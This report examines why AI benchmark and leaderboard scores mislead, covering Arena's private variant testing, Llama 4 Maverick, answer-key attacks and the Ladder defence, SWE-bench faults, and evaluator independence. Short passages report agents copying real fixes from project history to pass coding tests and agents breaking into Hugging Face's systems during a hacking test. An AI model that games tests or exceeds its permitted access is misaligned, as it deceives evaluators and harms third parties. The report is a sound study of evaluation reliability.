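One of the appendix's examples uses a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant. With those values, the formula gives a gain of 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for 10. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a true spread of about 46. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation, which LMArena criticised for drawing ratings from a bell curve with an arbitrary width.

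Even 50 points is somewhat high for a true spread of 20, because √(2 ln *N*) overstates the expected maximum. For 20 variants, the formula gives 2.45, but the exact value is 1.87, which lowers the gain to about 39 points.

LMArena ran its own simulation with real Arena data and found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena assumed that all 50 variants were identical, so the whole gain came from luck. For the same case, the formula of Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points, or 14.3 with the exact maximum. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds, and mainly disagree about variants that differ in how much voters like them.

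Splitting the expected gain into luck and real differences shows how much this matters. The table uses the exact maximum.

| Variants tested | Votes for each | Expected gain | Due to luck | Due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 identical ones | 3,000 | 14.3 points | 14.3 points | 0 |
| 20 with a true spread of 20 points | 3,000 | 39.2 points | 3.6 points | 35.6 points |
| 20 with a true spread of 20 points | 1,000 | 42.6 points | 9.9 points | 32.7 points |

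New votes remove the part due to luck, as LMArena says. How fast this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If the rating gives old and new votes equal weight, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. If only new votes count, the bias disappears at once.

New votes do not remove the part of the advantage due to real differences between variants, because new voters will probably like the chosen variant as much as the old ones did. LMArena doesn't consider this a problem, and its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is reasonable if the developer releases the variant it chose, since users then get the model that earned the rating. But the ranking of developers still depends partly on how many variants each one tested. A company that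 tests 20 variants can rank above one that makes slightly better models but submits only one.

Luck may also matter more on Arena than on a fixed benchmark, where the scores of related variants are correlated. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants on a fixed benchmark need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the random errors in their scores are less correlated.

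### The live tests

Singh and colleagues checked the simulation by submitting some of Cohere's own models to Arena. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were not substantially different, because their confidence intervals overlapped. (It gives the lower score as 1054.) Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the standard error of the difference was about 15 points, and a 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. But that variation was enough to move the same model past four competitors, which was the researchers' point.

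The two different variants probably did differ in quality, even though their intervals also overlap slightly, because requiring no overlap is too strict a test. Their 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the variants were equally good. The size of the difference is very uncertain, however. One pair is also not enough to estimate how widely Meta's 27 variants differed, and the simulated gain depends almost entirely on that spread.

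### Models made for voters

A variant that wins more votes on Arena isn't necessarily better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena conversations. They tested each version on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks.

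LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and so can't show what would happen on the live site. The researchers reply, in effect, that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That makes it a sensible substitute for comparing ordinary models, but the correlation might be weaker for models trained specifically to do well on it.

Developers that test more variants also collect more conversations to train on. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. Most of that difference arises because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings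 it to about 39%.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, is the clearest case of a model made for voters. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second. It wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, it fell to fifth.

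The Maverick weights that were free to download came from a different version than the one that ranked second on Arena. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The difference in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models had similar ratings. Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its second place got a model that voters liked much less.

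Meta had labelled its submitted model "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said it would tighten its rules and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta denied separate allegations that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

Luck can't explain a difference this large. Arena released more than 2,000 votes on the experimental version, and further votes would probably have confirmed that people liked it. It is not publicly known whether Meta chose that version from the 27 variants because of its Arena score.

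### What Arena's rules allow now

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), still lets a developer test several unreleased variants under code names, subject to capacity. The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a variant before the test is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

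Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant permanently | No: results for unreleased models are private |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
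| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Mostly equal chances for public models, with more votes for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Yes |

The policy does address the Maverick problem. The leaderboard now includes only publicly available models and those about to be released. For an unreleased model, the developer must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the released version. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

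If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not specify a number. LMArena's 2025 reply proposed 2,000 votes, but only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel.

Under these rules, a developer can still try 27 variants and list the one voters like best, but it has to release that variant. Leaderboard readers can't see how many others it tried.

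Arena is now a large business, and its customers include the developers it ranks. The Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) says that Arena began selling detailed analyses of models' performance to developers and other companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had brought annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A stricter limit on private testing would now restrict paying customers, and a detailed analysis of what voters like can help a developer choose between variants, though none of this shows that customers get better ratings.

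### Guessing a hidden answer key

A developer can also use its submissions to learn about the secret answers if the platform keeps them fixed. Changing one answer at a time, as in the chemistry example, reveals the whole key but takes a submission for nearly every question. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster way to raise a score that requires no model.

Suppose that a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the platform shows the score of every submission. The attacker then takes three steps:

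1. Submit 400 sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. Make a final sheet by giving each question the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

A random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the kept sheets average about 50.6%. Each of them is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any question. A majority vote of 200 such sheets combines these small advantages and scores about 57%, while the best single sheet out of the 400 would score only about 52.3%.

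With 1,600 random sheets, the final score would be about 64%. The gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. The final sheet would still be right only half the time on any questions outside the 4,000.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, the competition site, and the score rose quickly above the true 50%. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which was far too precise to interfere with the attack. To interfere with it on 4,000 questions, the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1.6 percentage points.

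Hosted evaluation doesn't rule out this attack, even if the questions are secret as well as the answers. A developer could upload a program that turns the text of any question into an arbitrary but fixed yes or no. After trying 400 such programs, it could upload one that takes the majority vote of those that scored well. Anyone who inspected the code would notice this, but a platform that tests models through an API can't see the code.

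The attack works best when there are few possible answers. It would be useless on the chemistry test, where random numbers are almost never right, or on a test that asks for working software. A more realistic worry on such tests is that a developer submits genuine models, keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the rest. Some of those changes will have helped only on that test's questions.

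### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what a developer learns from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 82, a submission that scores 82.6 leaves the leaderboard at 82. One that scores 83.4 changes it to 83, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

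An attacker who submits 400 random answer sheets to the Ladder sees the same score almost every time and can't tell which sheets did well. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack by keeping only the sheets that raised the displayed score. The final score was still no further from the truth than the luckiest random sheet's score would be.

They also prove a guarantee that holds whatever strategy the developer uses. With high probability, the displayed best score differs from the true best by at most an amount that grows in proportion to

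(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

On a 4,000-question test, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this limit by about 11%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase makes the attack's potential gain about ten times as large, until the score approaches 100%. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Earlier work had shown that no practical method can score every submission accurately once a developer has made enough of them, each based on the results of the last.

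The proven limit is loose in absolute terms. With 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the inequality behind it guarantees only that the error is below about 21 points, even with the best choice of margin. The simulated attack is therefore better evidence that the Ladder works on tests of a realistic size.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version that sets its own margin. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were between submissions whose scores were too close to separate statistically. The original leaderboard had shown little sign of overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition.

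A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own previous best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the Ladder to each place in the ranking instead of to each team, which makes extra accounts useless. The Ladder also hides honest developers' real improvements when they are smaller than the margin.

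### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions show how much repeated submission inflates scores when people are trying to build good models. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part and a private part. During the competition, participants see only their scores on the public part. Their scores on the private part, which they see at the end, decide the winner. If participants have adapted their models to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

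Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored on accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within 2 points in either direction, and public scores did not tend to be higher. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed almost no difference.

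Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, the public score was noticeably too high in only one competition, by about one point. These submissions should be the most inflated, since their developers had the most success with the public part. More sensitive statistical tests found more small gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting may have occurred.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but all five had an unusual test set. One did not split its public and private data randomly. Another had only 90 public examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. The other two had 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

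*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result surprising, since many researchers had expected heavy reuse of test sets to cause trouble. Blum and Hardt had already offered a possible explanation. If developers pay attention to a score only when it is well above their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

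There are two reasons not to rely on the Kaggle result for current leaderboards. First, many popular benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, have far fewer than 10,000 examples. Second, Kaggle's participants knew that the private part of the test set would decide the winner, so they gained nothing by inflating their public scores, whereas a permanent leaderboard with a single test set ranks developers by their public scores.

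### Comparing the remedies

Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a developer tried and correct for it. Singh and colleagues consider this the most important change and see no scientific reason to let developers hide results. Developers do have commercial reasons, since the scores could reveal unfinished products. Some would probably move their private testing elsewhere if every score were published.

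A platform could instead publish only the number of variants. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for this number, along with a record showing that they settled on the variants before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen warn that a number declared by the developer proves little by itself. But Arena runs the tests, so it already knows how many variants each developer has tested and could publish the count without revealing names or scores.

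Limits on submissions reduce the gain but don't remove it. If the variants had a true spread of 20 points and received 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 would gain about 42 points on average and the best of 3 about 18. But the limit Singh and colleagues suggest applies to variants tested at the same time, so a developer that replaced its three variants every month would still test 27 in nine months. Roelofs and colleagues also doubt that limiting the reuse of a test set makes results more reliable, because they found little overfitting in competitions with thousands of submissions.

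Fresh test data is the most effective remedy for luck and for attacks on the answer key, because a developer can't have adapted its model to questions it has had no feedback on. Arena gets new prompts from its visitors every day. The owner of a fixed benchmark has to write new questions or hold some back, and the held-back questions become less useful each time developers see scores from them.

More data from the same test doesn't help when a developer has built a model to suit that test. The experimental Maverick would probably have kept winning votes from new visitors. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered it by only three places, while the downloadable version ranked 30 places below it. Requiring the tested model to be the released one would have prevented that mismatch, but a buyer would still need results from a different kind of test to learn whether a model that pleases Arena's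 voters is also good at other work.

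## What can go wrong when a third party runs the test?

An evaluator with nothing to gain can ask every model the same questions and still publish a misleading score. Its setup may suit some models better than others, and its benchmark may mark correct answers as wrong. The evaluator also usually needs something from the developers, if only access to their models.

### The same setup for all, or the best setup for each

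The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It gives every model the same simple harness, Terminus-2, whose only tool is a terminal. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' own scores and, for OpenAI's models, with scores in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| Model | Common harness | Codex | Developer's score |
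|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the common harness but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' own scores. With 731 tasks, a lead has to exceed about 5.1 points to be statistically significant, so only the common-harness lead is clearly significant.

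The common harness understated OpenAI's models by different amounts. Switching to Codex raised the full GPT-5.4's score by 4.2 points, GPT-5.4 nano's by 14.7, and the older GPT-5's by about 25. Someone choosing a cheap model for use in Codex would be badly misled by the first column. But a common harness doesn't always understate a model, since Opus 4.6 scored higher in it than Anthropic had reported.

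The right setup depends on the reader. Results from one common harness are more useful to a company that builds its own agent and wants to plug in a model, while results from the developer's product are more useful to a programmer who will use that product. Giving each model its best setup is hard because the evaluator may have only days to find it, while the developer has had months. Even with Codex, CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was 3 points below OpenAI's.

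*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a sensible compromise in which the auditor runs the test with both a standard setup and the developer's own tools, and reports both numbers. This costs about twice as much. The proposal also has the developer tell the auditor which tests to run, so the developer could still leave out the benchmarks on which its model does badly.

Evaluators also change their own setups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade may score higher than one tested before it solely because of the harness. Epoch AI also uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines. A model that solves 363 of them scores 75.0%, but on all 500 it could score from 72.6% to 75.8%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves.

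### Keeping the questions secret

An evaluator that sends questions to a developer's API risks disclosing "the test" to the "tested", as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* puts it. The developer could write answers to the questions and train its next model on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the model, its most valuable property. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides.

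The usual safeguard is a contract in which the developer agrees not to log the evaluator's questions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Safety Institute names such guarantees as a way to protect its tests. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that these agreements have long kept outside evaluators' questions confidential at Google. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

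Evaluators can also replace questions after use. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts for AILuminate, its set of safety tests, so that it can rotate them. Leaking a question then gives little advantage, because the next model gets a different one. But writing good questions is expensive, and a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the evaluator has to retest earlier models on the new set for a fair comparison.

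A newer approach is to run the model in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first evaluation of this kind on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One of the evaluators was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that used AILuminate's reserve prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the method works roughly like this:

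1. Google and the evaluator each submit the code they want to run.
2. Each side approves the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, but the blacked-out parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code it is running.
4. The model and the questions enter the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answers there.
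5. Only the party that both sides agreed on in advance can decrypt the results, which in this case was AVERI.

The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code stayed outside the checks because rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts was too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation, so the evaluator still has to trust Google to some extent.

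Encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, and most of the extra work is in legal agreements and code review. Model size is a harder limit, because no one has yet shown the technique working on a cluster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest model of its generation, fitted on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's Muse Spark Open would need at least 21 such processors for its weights alone, at two bytes per parameter.

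### Which model answered?

A developer can update the model behind an API without changing its name, so a score from March may describe a model that nobody can use in June.

Dated version names, such as gpt-4-0613, are the simplest remedy. The name identifies the version the developer says it is running, and others can request the same version until the developer retires it. An evaluator can also repeat part of the test from time to time to look for unannounced changes, but this catches only large ones, since small changes look the same as ordinary variation between runs.

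A model tested before release may also be unfinished. The UK institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model and available earlier, but it called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* wants developers to submit a nearly final model at least a week before release, and concedes that it is difficult to check whether that model matches the released one. The version of Llama 4 Maverick tested on Arena differed considerably from the one people can download.

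Enclaves may eventually help here too. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that lets users verify that the model answering them complies with an audit. For this to work on a commercial service, the provider would have to run its customers' requests on the same kind of hardware.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

None of these safeguards helps if the benchmark itself is faulty, because running a bad test under identical conditions still produces bad results.

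SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. It grades the model's solution with the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own. The programmers didn't write those tests to judge other people's solutions, and some reject correct ones. OpenAI therefore had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely include Verified scores in the results tables they publish with new models.

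On 23 February 2026, OpenAI gave it up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix with another name failed.
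- In 26, the tests covered extra work. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so 59.4% (82 tasks) isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

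Some models had information about the tasks that the descriptions didn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which together are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter required by the hidden tests but not by the task description, and the software version that had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each one gained from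 it.

Contamination does more damage to a ranking than the broken tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 did, since fixing those tasks raised scores but hardly changed the order of the agents. Contamination can change the order because one model may have memorised more of the answers than another, and running both models on the same machine doesn't remove that advantage.

### The replacement was faulty too

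OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported problems found in an outside audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Claude did part of the analysis. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, the tests required a bug to be present, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI audited the benchmark itself a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

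The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so models must also have passed many broken ones. Tests that are too lenient explain some of these passes, and cheating may explain others. CAIS found that agents could look up the real fix in a project's saved history or download it from GitHub, and blocked both routes before running its own tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the project history.

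One third party found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro months before OpenAI confirmed them, and another was the first to stop using it. Outside evaluators can't prevent faulty tests, but they have less reason than a model's developer to keep using a benchmark because the model does well on it. CAIS's comparison of harnesses uses the same faulty tasks, so it is more informative about differences between setups than about how well any model can program.

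### Would an audit trail help?

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Next to its scores, a leaderboard would publish

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the descriptions don't state
- what the organisers did to limit leaks
- the remaining uncertainty
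- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score could distinguish models that tie on the ordinary leaderboard. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but one solves 20 of the 82 faulty tasks and the other solves 50. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first scores 380/418, or 90.9%, and the second 350/418, or 83.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation exactly because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall findings without a label for each task. The labels already exist, so publishing them would take little work.

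A public audit trail has drawbacks while the benchmark is still in use. A list of hidden requirements gives hints about the tasks, and models may later train on it. For a secret test, organisers could publish only totals. A developer could also report selectively by arguing for whichever definition of "clean" favours its model, so an independent auditor should choose the clean subset before anyone calculates the second score. Tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may be flawed too. A model may solve them consistently because the tests are too easy.

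Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, where it is needed more because outsiders can't audit them as they can public ones. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

### Who pays the evaluator?

Few organisations can test leading models without help from the companies that make them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and free computing from the companies it works with. AVERI refuses cash from such companies and their executives but accepts free API use from six of the companies. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and Arena sells analyses to developers whose models it ranks.

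In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps less direct ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a test of oil companies if the evaluators had the same kinds of ties. The map doesn't show that any of these ties changed a result, and Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure and public trust, not individual intentions. Such ties matter a great deal when the evidence is confidential and readers have only the evaluator's word, but less for a benchmark score that anyone can recompute from published records.

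The prospect of future access may influence an evaluator more than past funding does, because an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get the next model early. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) raises this as one of several objections to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. Another is that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers.

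The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks for protection from retaliation, including continued funding after an unflattering report. A company could still pay for its own evaluation under these terms. The letter asks for the right protections, but someone other than the company would have to enforce them.

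Several people have suggested ways to keep whoever pays for an evaluation from controlling it. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has raised the idea of pooled industry funding and a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends non-profits that take money from companies, governments and donors but could survive losing any one of them.

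Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading developers would fund. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's testing centre (now CAISI) and now runs an AI company, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He wants CAISI to publish a set of evaluations of leading models. But public money doesn't guarantee good access. Taylor himself says the centre's first team had neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the developers.

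Taylor compares public tests to cryptography, where algorithms remain secure even though everyone can see them. The comparison holds for test methods but not for test questions, because models can be trained on published questions. SWE-bench Verified lost its value partly because models had been trained on its questions. A public evaluator could publish its methods and grading rules while keeping its current questions secret.

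### What access is worth without the right to publish

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to get useful results now that key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Two cases from August 2026 show why a promise of access isn't enough.

In AVERI's enclave test, the evaluator queried Gemini, a proprietary model, in secret. It then gave Google a confidential report, and no score became public. The project succeeded as a trial of the method but gave readers no evidence about Gemini.

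METR investigated an incident in which agents using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test of hacking ability. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, reconstructed much of what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, and published their findings. But MINT Research reports that the investigation's scope, agreed with OpenAI, excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so readers did not learn why the model was inclined to act this way.

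Limited access can also weaken the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. A rushed evaluator may fail to draw out an ability the model has. On a coding leaderboard, this lowers the model's score by a few points, but on a test of dangerous abilities it can make an unsafe model look safe. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

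*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance, from short audits to continuous checks that a company would find hard to deceive. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is also about safety. An evaluator comparing how well two released models write code needs only ordinary access, a sound test and permission to publish.

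### When the platform closes

A third party can also shut down its service. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. That year, Meta also closed Papers with Code, a free site that linked research papers to their code and kept tables of the best published scores.

Papers with Code mostly collected results that researchers had reported themselves, so when it closed, readers lost a convenient index but the papers remained. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran the models itself, so after it closed, nobody could get a score for a new model from the same system, and its rankings covered only models available before then.

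Others can keep running the test if the platform has published its harness, settings and outputs, as Codabench did for organisers who moved their contests from CodaLab.

### Faults that developers' own scores share

Most of these problems also affect self-reported results, often in a worse form.

| Problem | When a third party runs the test | When the developer runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The setup suits one model better | Any model may lose out | The developer's rivals usually lose out |
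| The developer can see the questions | Usually, if it hosts the model | Always |
| The tested model differs from the released one | Possible | Possible, as with o3 |
| The benchmark has faulty or leaked tasks | Affects the score | Affects the score in the same way |
| The tester benefits from a particular result | Sometimes, through fees or future access | Nearly always |
| Testing ends | When money or access runs out | When the developer loses interest |

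Third parties need someone else's permission to test a model, and they could lose access after a bad result. This is the main problem they face that developers testing their own models don't.

Faulty tasks are the hardest problem to detect by comparing a developer's score with an outside evaluator's. If both scores on SWE-bench Verified are 80%, the agreement suggests that the developer ran the test properly, but both still come from the same 500 tasks, including the 82 faulty ones.
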